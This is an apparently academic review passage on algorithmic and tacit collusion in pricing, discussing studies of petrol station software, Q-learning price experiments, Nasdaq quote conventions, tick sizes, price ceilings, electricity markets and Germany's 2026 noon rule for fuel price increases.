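The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there is no record of which stations adopted it or when. Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing that would be typical of software, and used the dates of those changes as adoption dates. Most of the changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which is some reassurance that the method works.

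Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station that expects business to improve might be more willing to pay for software, and its margins would have risen even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margins. A decision at headquarters makes adoption more likely at all the brand's stations, including those where local conditions have not changed.

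Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, as the 2020 version of Assad and colleagues' paper reported. Frick reports that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted, and did not change significantly when a station adopted alone. The margin is only the part of the price above cost, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.

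This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitors hadn't adopted it. The increase also took a couple of years to develop, which would fit programs, or the people who run them, gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

The study has limits that better statistics could not fully remove. The adoption dates are estimates, so some stations may be in the wrong group. The instrument would also give misleading results if headquarters changed other parts of their pricing strategy when they bought the software. Because the software is proprietary, nobody outside the companies can check whether its prices depend on threats, shared errors or fixed rules for responding to rivals.

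The software may not have much in common with the programs in the simulations. Werner notes that the petrol pricing systems researchers have described use neural networks that learn from existing data instead of experimenting in the market. The simulated programs also learn slowly. Two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 periods, around a third of what Frick's programs needed and about 2% of what Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. If the software did raise margins, it probably did not do so by learning from scratch as those programs do.

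## Limits on which prices may be charged

Many markets limit which prices sellers may charge. An exchange may set the smallest amount by which two quotes can differ, or a law may cap an interest rate. When the allowed prices are far apart, a seller must cut its price by more to undercut a rival.

This matters most when the cheapest seller gets every customer. Suppose two sellers share such a market, buyers purchase the same amount whatever the price, and each unit sells for m more than it costs. If the smallest allowed cut is s, a seller that undercuts earns m − s on each unit in the market, while one that keeps to the high price earns m/2. If punishment then reduces profit to zero, the critical discount factor is

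(m − s − m/2)/(m − s) = 1 − m/(2(m − s)).

The patience the sellers need is 0.5 when the price step is tiny, 0.44 when it is a tenth of the margin and 0.33 when it is a quarter. When the step is half the margin, the sellers need no patience because undercutting earns nothing extra. These figures are the most favourable to the sellers, because a coarse grid can also let a price war stop at a higher price, as in the two-seller example.

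The grid also affects what a program can learn. With n prices on the grid, a Q-learning program that remembers both sellers' last prices needs a table with n³ cells. If n is small, it can update each cell many times. The effect on prices is unclear. More updates could help two programs settle on high prices, but could also help each learn what it would earn by undercutting the other.

### The price-grid experiment

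Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices available in Calvano and colleagues' market but kept the same range, from 1.43 to 1.97. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs on each price grid for two million steps. The number of cells and the steps per cell in the table follow from these settings.

| Prices on the grid | Size of one step | Cells per program | Training steps per cell | Average collusion index |
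|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.039 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.003 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The average price fell from about 1.76 on the coarsest grid to about 1.58 on the finest, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Most of the drop came between the grids with 15 and 50 prices.

The higher cost of undercutting on a coarse grid cannot explain much of this, because customers in this market switch gradually and the most profitable cut is not the smallest one. If both sellers charge 1.76, the demand formula implies that a seller gains most in a single period by cutting to about 1.60, which raises its profit by about 9%. That is four steps down on the 15-price grid, and cutting to the closest prices on the grid is almost exactly as profitable, so the coarse grid barely reduces the gain from undercutting.

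That leaves learning, but the experiment's design makes its effect hard to judge. Training stayed at two million steps, so the programs with finer grids had much less practice per cell. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the cells never received an update. The experiment shows that programs with many prices and little training per price charge less, but not what they would charge after equal practice, which would take about 4.7 billion steps for the 200-price grid. On the 15-price grid, one run of 10 million steps also ended at 0.64, so longer training may not lower prices there. The paper has no such run for a finer grid.

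The narrow spread of the results on finer grids is another reason for caution. The standard deviation of the collusion index across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200. One step on the 100-price grid changes the index by about 0.012, so the pairs' average prices typically differed by less than a step. Pairs that had each reached their own arrangement would probably differ more, as they did on the coarse grid. Such uniform results look more like a product of the training schedule that all the pairs shared, so an index of 0.23 may not reflect any coordination.

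*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) also found that the number of prices on the grid matters when two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices. With few prices, the sellers could settle on a constant collusive price. With more, prices increasingly cycled, falling and then jumping back up, but stayed above the competitive level on average. In both experiments, a finer grid disrupted steady high prices without making the market fully competitive.

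A platform that offered more prices might therefore end up with lower ones, but this would depend partly on the programs learning slowly. Programs that apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices, as neural networks can, may not need much more training on a finer grid.

### The quotes that Nasdaq dealers avoided

Sellers can also make the grid coarser themselves. On the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s, dealers called market makers posted a bid, the price at which they would buy a share, and an ask, the price at which they would sell one. They earned the difference, called the spread, and investors paid it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents.

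Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. Using only even eighths kept the spread on those stocks at 25 cents or more. A preference for wide spreads alone would not produce this pattern, because a spread of 3/8 always includes one odd eighth.

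No rule required dealers to avoid quoting prices in odd eighths. Avoiding them doubled the smallest amount by which anyone could improve on a rival's quote, and a single odd-eighth quote was enough to reveal a dealer who had abandoned the practice. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) shows in a model that dealers can use this practice to coordinate on wider spreads. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) cites a newspaper report that dealers harassed others who narrowed the spread, which would be punishment in the ordinary sense.

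Other economists disputed that this was collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a dealer chosen in advance instead of the one with the best quote. A dealer then gains little by quoting a better price. On this view, ordinary economic differences between stocks explain which ones lacked odd eighths. In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, Barclay (1997) studied stocks that left Nasdaq and linked avoiding odd eighths to larger spreads, but he also consulted for the investors who sued the dealers.

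The dealers' reaction to the publicity is hard to reconcile with a purely economic explanation. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on the 27th several dealers began to use more odd eighths. Trading costs and brokers' arrangements had not changed overnight. However, dealers who feared a lawsuit might have dropped the habit even if it was innocent. Brokerage firms agreed in 1997 to pay about $900 million to end the investors' suit, without admitting wrongdoing, so the settlement did not show whether the dealers had colluded either.

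Regulators also let more traders compete with the dealers. New rules, introduced from January 1997, added orders from electronic trading networks to Nasdaq's display of the best quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Traders outside the dealers' convention could then offer better prices where investors would see them.

Petrol stations may have a similar habit. Lewis (2015), in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations*, found that American stations charged more, and changed their prices less often, in places where more prices ended in an odd digit, especially 5 or 9. The relationship remained after controlling for other market features. But stations with little competition may find it easier to stick to such prices, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the Nasdaq case.

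### Minimum price steps and learning market makers

US shares now trade in cents, and programs set many of the quotes. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, study how the minimum price step, or tick, affects programs that learn from their own profits without seeing their rivals' quotes. In their model, each market maker chooses how much to charge above the middle of the market, from 0 to 2. Market maker i wins the next trade with probability

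e^(−μaᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−μaⱼ),

where aᵢ is its charge and the sum covers all the market makers. The cheapest one is the most likely to win but does not always do so, for example because its quote may arrive late. A larger μ makes price more decisive.

With I market makers and no tick, the one-shot equilibrium is a charge of I/(μ(I − 1)). With a tick of size ϑ, both competitive and more profitable equilibria can exist. Every price on the grid between these two limits is a one-shot equilibrium if all the market makers charge it:

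ϑI / [(I − 1)(e^(μϑ) − 1)] and ϑI / [(I − 1)(1 − e^(−μϑ))].

For two market makers and μ = 2, the equilibrium charge without a tick is 1. A tick of 1 gives equilibria at 1 and 2, a tick of 0.5 gives 1 and 1.5, and a tick of 0.1 gives 1 and 1.1. When both market makers charge 2, each expects to earn 1 per trade, and one that cut its charge to 1 would expect only 0.88. Both can therefore keep charging 2 without valuing future profits or threatening to retaliate. With a tick of 0.5, a market maker that cut its charge from 2 to 1.5 would expect to earn 1.10, so 2 is no longer an equilibrium.

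Cartea and colleagues prove that, with two market makers and two possible charges, several learning methods settle on one of these equilibria, depending on where they start. With a tick of 1 and μ = 2, about 76% of starting points lead to a charge of 1, and the rest lead to a charge of 2.

Cartea and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for any equilibrium above the lowest one. This is broader than the usual meaning, because these prices hold without retaliation. The researchers argue that the learning process still includes a gradual form of punishment, since a program whose rival starts competing will slowly learn to compete too. That is true, but a program that only follows its own profits would react the same way to any change that made the low price more profitable.

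As the tick gets smaller, the programs end up above the lowest equilibrium more often, but they gain less from it because the highest equilibrium is closer to the competitive price. They also take longer to settle. The main exception is Q-learning. Q-learning programs without memory often reached prices above even the highest one-shot equilibrium, or settled on unequal prices even though one of them could have earned more by changing its own, so a smaller tick does not limit their profits in the same way.

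Whether a high spread is an equilibrium can depend on which lower spread is available. In one of Han's examples, two market makers can choose a spread of 0.1 or 0.8, and the one with the lower spread gets the trade. If both charge 0.8, they earn 0.4 each, and undercutting would earn only 0.1, so both charging 0.8 is an equilibrium, as is both charging 0.1. If the lower option is 0.41 instead, undercutting earns slightly more than 0.4, and the only equilibrium is for both to charge 0.41, earning about 0.2 each. Even then, Q-learning programs that favoured the high spread at the start could fail to reach the lower one.

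The tick can also make other remedies less effective. Some exchanges pay market makers a rebate on each trade, funded by a fee on investors, to encourage better quotes. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) found in simulations that a small rebate may not be enough to make market makers narrow the spread by a whole tick. Investors then pay the fee on top of the old spread.

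A later paper, *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026), also supports small ticks. It studies programs that set both a bid and an ask and have no internal regret, meaning that in the long run a program could not have earned more by replacing every use of one quote with some other quote. Onger and Foscari prove that, under a technical condition on how the asset's value varies, the average quotes of such programs approach the competitive ones as the tick shrinks. In their simulations, quotes also moved towards competitive levels, though not smoothly. Like Cartea and colleagues' result, this limits how far above the competitive level prices can stay on a fine grid. It also does not cover standard Q-learning, which does not guarantee the regret condition. They also show that competitive spreads widen in proportion to the asset's volatility, so wide spreads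 that all dealers adopt at once are not proof of collusion.

Evidence from real exchanges also supports smaller ticks, up to a point. According to *Tick Size Wars*, when some exchanges cut their tick, they immediately took business from those that had not, including the Oslo Stock Exchange, and trading costs fell. Costs fell most for stocks whose spreads the old tick had kept from narrowing. But *When Bigger is Better* (Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec, 2022) finds that economically trivial ticks encourage undercutting that harms the market. If a trader can jump ahead by offering a negligibly better price, others have less reason to post good quotes. The best tick for investors is therefore probably small, but not as small as possible.

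### Ceilings and floors

Unlike a large price step, a price ceiling above the competitive price lets sellers undercut each other as finely and punish as severely as before, so the critical discount factor for any price that remains legal does not change. The ceiling could still help sellers collude by giving them an obvious price to aim for. Whether buyers lose depends on what sellers would have charged without the ceiling, because it protects buyers if that price would have been higher.

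The best-known evidence comes from American credit cards in the 1980s, when most issuers in the data faced a state limit on interest rates. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) reports that well over half of the issuers charged exactly the maximum. This alone does not show collusion, since an issuer that would like to charge more will also stop at the limit. Knittel and Stango therefore use a statistical model to separate those issuers from ones that could have charged less but matched the ceiling anyway. They conclude that this tacit collusion was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain as the market became national. One possible reason is that issuers increasingly competed with rivals from states with other ceilings, or none. But the conclusion depends on how well the model estimates the rate each issuer would have charged without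 a limit, which nobody can observe.

Petrol prices in Canada show a similar pattern, but the cause is less certain. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study of weekly prices in eight cities from 1999 to 2007. Where Atlantic provinces had introduced ceilings, prices were higher than expected from a comparison with cities in Ontario and Quebec. The study could not confirm collusion because it lacked data on individual firms.

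Laboratory evidence conflicts with the credit card data. Engelmann and Müller designed experimental markets in which a price ceiling should have been especially likely to serve as a target for collusion, but found that it did not make collusion more likely. The results may differ because banks had years to settle on a common rate, while people in a laboratory have an hour or two. Alternatively, the credit card model may have misclassified some issuers held back by the ceiling as colluders. The experiment is the cleaner test because the experimenters knew each seller's costs and what it would have charged in a single round.

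Neither kind of evidence involves learning programs. In a Q-learning program's table, a price ceiling is the last column and is treated like any other. If a ceiling served as a target for such programs, that would probably be because the people who set them up used it to choose the range of prices.

A price floor can make collusion harder, as in the two-seller example, but it can also raise what buyers pay even without collusion. A large tick also raises what they pay, because the lowest charge above zero is one tick. In Cartea and colleagues' model with two market makers and μ = 4, the competitive charge without a tick is 0.5. With a tick of 1, investors pay at least 1, even if the programs settle on the lowest equilibrium.

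A price floor also makes the collusion index easy to misread. If the floor raises the one-shot equilibrium price and a researcher recalculates the index from that new baseline, the index can fall even though buyers pay more. The floor's effect on buyers should be measured by comparing prices with those in the same market without the floor.

### Network limits in an electricity market

Some limits restrict how many customers a seller can win by cutting its price, without restricting which prices it may charge. In many electricity markets, generators submit bids and an operator chooses the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry. If the line out of a region is full, a generator there cannot sell more by undercutting rivals on the other side. Those rivals can then charge more, with or without collusion.

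*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four learning generators in 18 versions of a small market, covering every combination of three levels of demand and three sets of generating costs, with and without limits on the power lines. The generators used neural networks to choose their bids and trained for 100,000 rounds. Markups were modest without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs.

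These markups are relative to the prices that would result if every generator bid its own cost. When generators have market power, those prices are lower than in the one-shot equilibrium, so a high markup alone does not mean prices are supracompetitive in the sense used for the pricing games above.

To look for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the markets with line limits. They wanted cases where behaviour was fairly stable, bids had not simply hit the maximum, and at least one generator could gain by changing its bid. They then ran three tests on each:

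- They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit for a while. In both markets with low demand, rivals responded with lower bids that hurt it, and later returned to their old bids. In the market with medium demand, they did not, and the generator kept its gain.
- They retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Bids did not consistently fall in any of the three markets, but the retaliation in the low-demand markets disappeared.
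- They let the generators take turns choosing the bid that was best for them at that moment. In the low-demand markets, profits rose at first and then generally fell below the level the programs had learned to maintain.

The two low-demand markets passed all three tests, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices in the third market to ordinary market power. In the second test, programs that could barely remember or plan still bid high, which suggests that market power also explains much of the price in the low-demand markets. The programs learned to retaliate, but it is unclear how much that raised prices.

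The tests also cannot show that line limits encourage collusion, because all three markets had them. They do not rule out the objection that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised about Q-learning. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not check whether rivals would react the same way to a higher bid, or whether a generator that planned around the retaliation could still profit. During training, the part of each program that evaluated its bids could also use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share.

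The study's simplified bids could also affect the result. Each program chooses a single number, the slope of a line that starts at its cost, instead of setting a separate price for each of 12 blocks of output. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that this makes collusion harder to find, so that any collusion they find would also be possible with unrestricted bids. But removing options can help sellers collude. A generator that can change only the slope cannot cut the price of one block and leave the others alone, and its rivals have fewer kinds of bid to learn to respond to. Training the same programs with all 12 prices would show whether the retaliation depends on this restriction.

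## Limits on when prices may be changed

A rule can limit when sellers may change their prices without limiting which prices they may charge. Petrol is a good market for studying such rules because several governments have restricted when stations may change prices and also collect price data. Germany's rule, in force since 1 April 2026, lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, and cut them at any time. Rivals can therefore respond to a cut within minutes, but no station can reverse a cut until the next noon.

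### Germany's noon rule

Before the rule, German petrol stations went through seven or eight price cycles a day and could change their prices more than 20 times, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). In each cycle, a sharp increase was followed by a series of smaller cuts, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Six companies make 84% of sales, and some stations use the pricing software described earlier.

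Beneath these cycles, prices followed a simpler daily pattern. In *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, Siemroth (2026) calculated average petrol prices by hour for weekdays in February 2026. They were highest between 7 and 8 a.m., at 187.9 cents a litre, and lowest between 7 and 8 p.m., at 178.1 cents.

The governing parties proposed the rule in March 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices. Their bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (Bundestag, 2026), mentions complaints from drivers who chose a cheap station on an app, only to find on arrival that the price had changed. Its main aim was to make price information more reliable. It left price cuts unrestricted to preserve competition. The package also strengthened the competition authority, and the parties expected the measures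 together to dampen prices.

The law, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), sets fines of up to €100,000 for raising prices at any other time. It has no expiry date, but the economy ministry must report on it after a year.

Some of the rule's supporters wanted a different version. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Professor Tomaso Duso für die öffentliche Anhörung*, Duso (2026) backed the rule as chair of the Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition. But he suggested first testing different hours in different regions, and urged parliament to let price apps show only the cheapest stations, so that stations would have to cut prices to be seen. The economist Justus Haucap, who later co-wrote the first study of the rule, also proposed limiting the apps. Parliament adopted neither proposal, and the same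 rule took effect for every station in the country on the same day.

### What happened to margins

Jung and colleagues compared the 14 days on either side of 1 April at about 15,000 stations. They defined the margin as the price without taxes and fees, minus the three-day average wholesale price in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. For each fuel, they fitted a trend to the margins before the rule and measured how far margins jumped from that trend when the rule began. They controlled for days of the week, public holidays, school holidays and permanent differences between stations.

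Petrol margins rose by an estimated 5 to 6 cents a litre, and diesel margins did not change significantly. The table shows the estimated jump in cents per litre with all controls included.

| Stations | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Independents and chains with fewer than 50 stations | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Chains with 50 to 399 stations | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Chains with 400 or more stations | 5.9 | 2.5 |
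| West | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| North | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| East | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| South | 6.4 | 3.9 |

With value-added tax, a jump of 5.7 cents adds nearly 7 cents at the pump, or about €3.40 on a 50-litre tank. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8 cents for petrol and −3 to 7 cents for diesel, so diesel may have seen no effect or an increase as large as petrol's. Diesel margins had swung by up to 20 cents in the two weeks before the rule, so the study was unlikely to detect a change of a few cents.

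The petrol effect was largest at the start. Margins peaked in the first week at about 8 cents above their 31 March level, then settled at slightly less than 6 cents above it. Easter fell in that week, which may explain part of the peak. How fast the effect faded depends on the calculation. In the main version, margins grew 0.1 cents a day more slowly after the rule than before it, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the version that separates chains by size, the difference is 0.4 cents a day, which would cancel most of the jump within two weeks if the earlier trend is the right comparison.

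The rule also changed the best time to buy. Prices are now lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon and highest from noon until 4 p.m. Jung and colleagues say margins are lower in the morning, but their estimates compare each hour's change with the change at midnight, so they do not show that mornings became cheaper than before. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, found that average petrol prices were higher at every hour of the day in the two weeks after the rule, although crude oil was about a cent cheaper.

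The study's main weakness is its lack of a control group. Because the rule applied everywhere at once, there were no unaffected German stations to compare against. The estimate assumes that margins would otherwise have continued their trend from the second half of March, but two weeks of data from early in an oil crisis are weak support for that assumption. It could fail because, as the bill itself notes, pump prices rise very quickly when oil gets more expensive and fall slowly when it gets cheaper. If wholesale prices fell in early April, margins would have widened for a while under any rule, and then narrowed again.

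Still, the rule probably had some effect on petrol. Petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their starting level before 1 April, then jumped by much more as soon as the rule began. A comparison with stations in neighbouring countries would be a better test, provided those countries did not change their own rules or taxes at the same time. The study also measures posted prices, not what drivers paid, and drivers who switched to filling up in the morning may have avoided some of the increase.

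### Later assessments, and whether the rule survives

Later assessments agree that the rule did not make fuel cheaper, but none supplies the missing comparison. In June the federal government's first assessment found that fuel had probably not become cheaper and that stations now changed prices only six or seven times a day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. In July the Federal Cartel Office's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reported far fewer price fluctuations. By then the government had also cut fuel tax and stations had passed on most of the cut, so comparing summer prices with March prices shows even less about the noon rule's effect.

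In September the motoring club ADAC called for the rule's abolition, partly because price swings within the day had become larger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). ADAC and the Cartel Office can both be right, because one large jump at noon can replace seven or eight smaller ones. Prices then fluctuate less often, but the gap between the day's highest and lowest price grows.

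Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026) reports about 10,000 recorded deviations from the rule in the state of Saxony-Anhalt by mid-July, or roughly one per station every five days. In April alone, 151 of the state's 450 stations deviated. If other states were similar, the April estimates are for a rule that many stations did not fully follow.

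Some sellers also dislike the rule. *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the independent stations that answered a survey by their trade association wanted to abolish it. This is surprising, because independents and small chains had the largest margin increases in April. They may have lost so many customers that the higher margin on each litre did not raise their profits, or their margins may have fallen since.

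The noon rule was still in force in late September 2026. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, was then about to discuss it at Schleswig-Holstein's request, according to dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). The government can suspend the rule by ordinance if both chambers agree. The economy minister has since drafted a cap on fuel prices for 2027 (*Was plant die Regierung 2027 beim Spritpreisdeckel*), but it is unclear whether the cap would replace the noon rule or operate alongside it.

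### How a fixed hour could help stations coordinate

If the rule did raise margins, it may have done so by helping stations coordinate. ZEW's press release on the study, *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, links higher average prices to the predictability of price changes, which is consistent with this explanation. The study does not test the mechanism directly, but it is plausible.

As with the Monday-morning schedule, a station that wants to lead prices upward knows when its rivals can follow. If they do not raise their prices at noon, it can cut its own again within minutes, so it loses very little by trying.

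The rule can also make undercutting less profitable. Suppose the two sellers from the whole-number game set prices hourly and both charge 5, earning 12.5 each per hour. One cuts to 4 and earns 24 in the first hour, a gain of 11.5. The other then matches the cut, and both earn 12. Without the rule, they might return to 5 an hour later, leaving the first seller with a net gain of 11. With the rule, they must stay at 4 or below until noon, and each loses 0.5 per hour. A seller who makes the cut immediately after noon loses 11.5 over the remaining 23 hours, which cancels the gain.

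The noon rule would make even a mild price war last longer. This matters for the kind of program Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied, whose price wars were too short and mild to deter a rival that planned ahead. But the effect weakens as the day goes on. A seller who cuts its price at 11 a.m. keeps nearly all of the 11.5, because both sellers can raise their prices an hour later. Undercutting should therefore be most common in the last hours before noon, which is also when German prices are now lowest.

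### How a single station could reach the same result

The other explanation does not require coordination. A station that cuts its price gives up the chance to charge more later in the day, so it has a reason to keep the price high even if it has no rivals. Denter works this out for a single station with two selling periods, the first starting at noon.

In each period the station sells d − p units, where p is its price and d is the level of demand, either high (d_H) or low (d_L). It sees the demand before it sets the price. Each unit costs c. If the station could set each price separately, it would charge (d + c)/2, which gives a high price p_H when demand is high and a low price p_L when demand is low. Under the rule, the second price cannot be above the first. Denter solves the problem backwards:

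1. In the second period, the station charges p_L if demand is low. If demand is high, it would like to charge p_H but can go no higher than its first price.
2. If demand is high in the first period, the station charges p_H. This is best for the current period and leaves every useful price available later.
3. If demand is low in the first period, the two goals conflict. Charging p_L is best now but prevents a higher price later.

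In the third case, let γ be the probability of high demand in the second period. As long as the station still sells something in the first period, its best price is

(p_L + γp_H)/(1 + γ).

This is an average of the low and high prices, with more weight on the high price when high demand is more likely.

For example, suppose the costs are zero, low demand is 10, high demand is 16 and γ is one half. The low price is then 5 and the high price is 8. When demand is low at first, the station charges 6 instead of 5. If demand is then high, the station must keep charging 6 instead of 8. Its average price over the two periods is 5.75 with or without the rule. Buyers as a group are better off because they gain more when demand is high than they lose when it is low.

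Prices rise on average only when the two levels of demand are far apart. If high demand is 40 instead of 16, the high price is 20. The station charges 20 in the first period even though demand is low and no buyer will pay more than 10. It sells nothing in that period because it prefers to wait for the chance of high demand.

Denter's condition for this outcome is too strict. It requires γ to be at least one half in this example, but comparing the profits shows that the station prefers a price of 20 once γ is above one eighth. The mistake is treating the best price at which the station still sells as the best price overall, without checking whether the station would earn more by selling nothing at first.

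Even with this correction, the model explains the German figures poorly. In the model, average prices rise only if stations drive away all their customers for part of the day, but German stations kept selling. The basic idea could still be right, because the results might change if demand responded differently to price or if stations competed with each other. Denter leaves out rivals to keep the mechanism clear and expects the incentive to remain when they are added, but has not shown that it would raise average prices.

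Obradovits (2014) models two competing stations whose customers can compare prices or wait. Under a rule like Austria's, the stations shift their prices between the two periods, but their total expected profit stays the same. Buyers are still worse off because some of them put up with waiting for a lower price. The model therefore explains how the rule could hurt drivers, but not why margins would rise.

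Siemroth's model even predicts lower prices. In it, two stations compete, and the share λ of customers who compare prices varies over the day. With no restriction, the price in each hour is c + τ/λ, where τ is the cost of driving to the other station. Morning commuters compare less, so they pay more. Under a rule that limits when prices may rise, a station that cuts its price in the evening must keep the low price the next morning. If increases are allowed only at 11 a.m., both stations charge the same price all day, which gives the lowest average price.

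The gain for buyers is small. If λ is 1 for half the sales and 0.75 for the other half, with a cost of 150 cents and τ at 28 cents, the average price is 182.7 cents without the rule and 182 cents with a single price for the whole day. In Germany, average margins rose instead, and prices were lowest in the morning, when stations had previously charged the most.

### What would separate the explanations

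Stations without nearby competitors provide the most useful test. They have no one to coordinate with, but they have the same reason as other stations to avoid a price cut they cannot reverse. If their margins rose as much as other stations' did, coordination would be an unlikely cause. Assad and colleagues made this comparison in their study of pricing software, and the German price data include the location of every station. Jung and colleagues report only differences by region and chain size.

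The chain-size result does not settle whether large chains led a coordinated increase. If they had, their margins might have risen the most, but instead rose the least. However, the difference from the smallest chains is only 0.8 cents, and Haucap suggests that large companies held back because they are more likely to attract the competition authority's attention. Small stations could also have followed prices that the large chains set.

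Tacit coordination that stations have to learn should raise prices gradually over months, while a single station's caution about irreversible cuts should affect prices straight away. The immediate jump in April fits caution better, though an obvious hour for increases might also have let experienced managers coordinate from the first day. The later decline fits neither explanation very well. It could reflect calmer oil markets, which would make stations less worried about being stuck with a low price, or it could mean that the oil crisis caused much of the jump.

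Researchers could also look at how neighbouring stations respond when one station does not raise its price at noon. If they quickly cut their prices, and by more than the loss of customers would justify, that would be evidence of retaliation, which a station that is only protecting its own options has no reason to carry out.

### Austria's conflicting estimates

Germany copied its rule from Austria, which has allowed price increases only at noon since 2011. Researchers have had much longer to study the Austrian rule, but they disagree about its effects.

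Most of the favourable evidence comes from comparisons with other countries. Siemroth reports that Dewenter and colleagues (2017) found lower fuel prices under the Austrian rule, and that Becker and colleagues (2021) found a substantial short-run fall. The latter study used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose prices had tracked Austria's before the rule. The German study lacks such a comparison, but the method works only if no other shock affected Austria and the comparison countries differently.

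Jung and colleagues nevertheless cite the same study by Becker and colleagues as showing no clear effect on average prices. The readings may differ because a short-run fall need not last. According to Siemroth, Bernhardt and colleagues (2025) suggest that greater price transparency may have offset part of the rule's initial benefit over time. The German fuel industry association en2x (2026) also argues that Austria saw no lasting fall in average prices, but its members had an interest in stopping the German rule.

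Laboratory evidence is less favourable. Denter reports that when participants set prices in Haucap and Müller's (2012) experimental markets, the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits. An experiment can separate the rule's effect from those of oil shocks and taxes, but its participants are not petrol companies and its buyers may not behave like drivers.

Austria also differs from Germany in what drivers can see. Its official price comparison shows only the cheapest half of stations, so a station that keeps its price high disappears from view. Duso cites work by Martin (2024) in support of this design, as do Jung and colleagues. If the display rule accounts for much of Austria's success, Germany copied Austria's limits on stations without the rule that makes them compete.

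### Fixed daily prices in Western Australia

Western Australia has a stricter rule. Since 2001, stations have had to report each day's prices to the state government by the afternoon before. Each price takes effect at 6 a.m., and the station cannot raise or lower it for 24 hours. The government publishes the prices in advance so that drivers can compare them.

Unlike the German rule, this one also delays rivals' response to a price cut by a whole day, which should make collusion harder. It also increases the risk for a station that tries to lead prices upward. In the whole-number game with daily prices, a seller who moves from 1 to 5 alone gives up 4.5 for the day. If its rival follows the next day, each earns 8 more per day than before, so the leader recovers its loss that day. The difficulty is getting the rival to understand what it is supposed to follow.

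*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces how stations in Perth, the state capital, solved this problem. It uses every station's prices over the first 15 years of the rule. BP, which had the largest network, began experimenting with the timing and size of its price changes. By around 2010, the main chains had settled into a weekly pattern in which prices jumped on Thursdays and then fell by about 2 cents a litre each day. Margins rose as the pattern became established. Byrne and de Roos interpret this as tacit collusion, with BP using its own prices to teach its rivals the pattern.

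The study is unusually good evidence of how collusion starts, because it follows the chains while they are still working out the pattern. It is weaker evidence about the rule's effect. Because every station's price was fixed for a day and published, BP's signals were probably easier to read, which may have helped the chains learn. But prices had been fixed this way for years before the coordinated pattern appeared, and other large Australian cities also have petrol price cycles without such a rule.

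This also limits what two weeks of data from Germany can show, because a study of Perth that ended shortly after the rule began would have missed the pattern.

### Why colluding sellers may want rigid prices

*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) shows why colluding sellers may choose to keep their prices the same when their costs change, even when no law requires it. In the paper's model, sellers can see each other's prices but not each other's costs, which vary randomly from period to period.

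For example, suppose two sellers compete for one customer who will pay up to 10. Each seller's cost is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and is known only to that seller. If both always charge 10, each makes the sale half the time and earns 3.5 on average. This wastes money because the higher-cost seller sometimes makes the sale. If the lower-cost seller always made the sale, still at 10, each would earn 3.75 on average.

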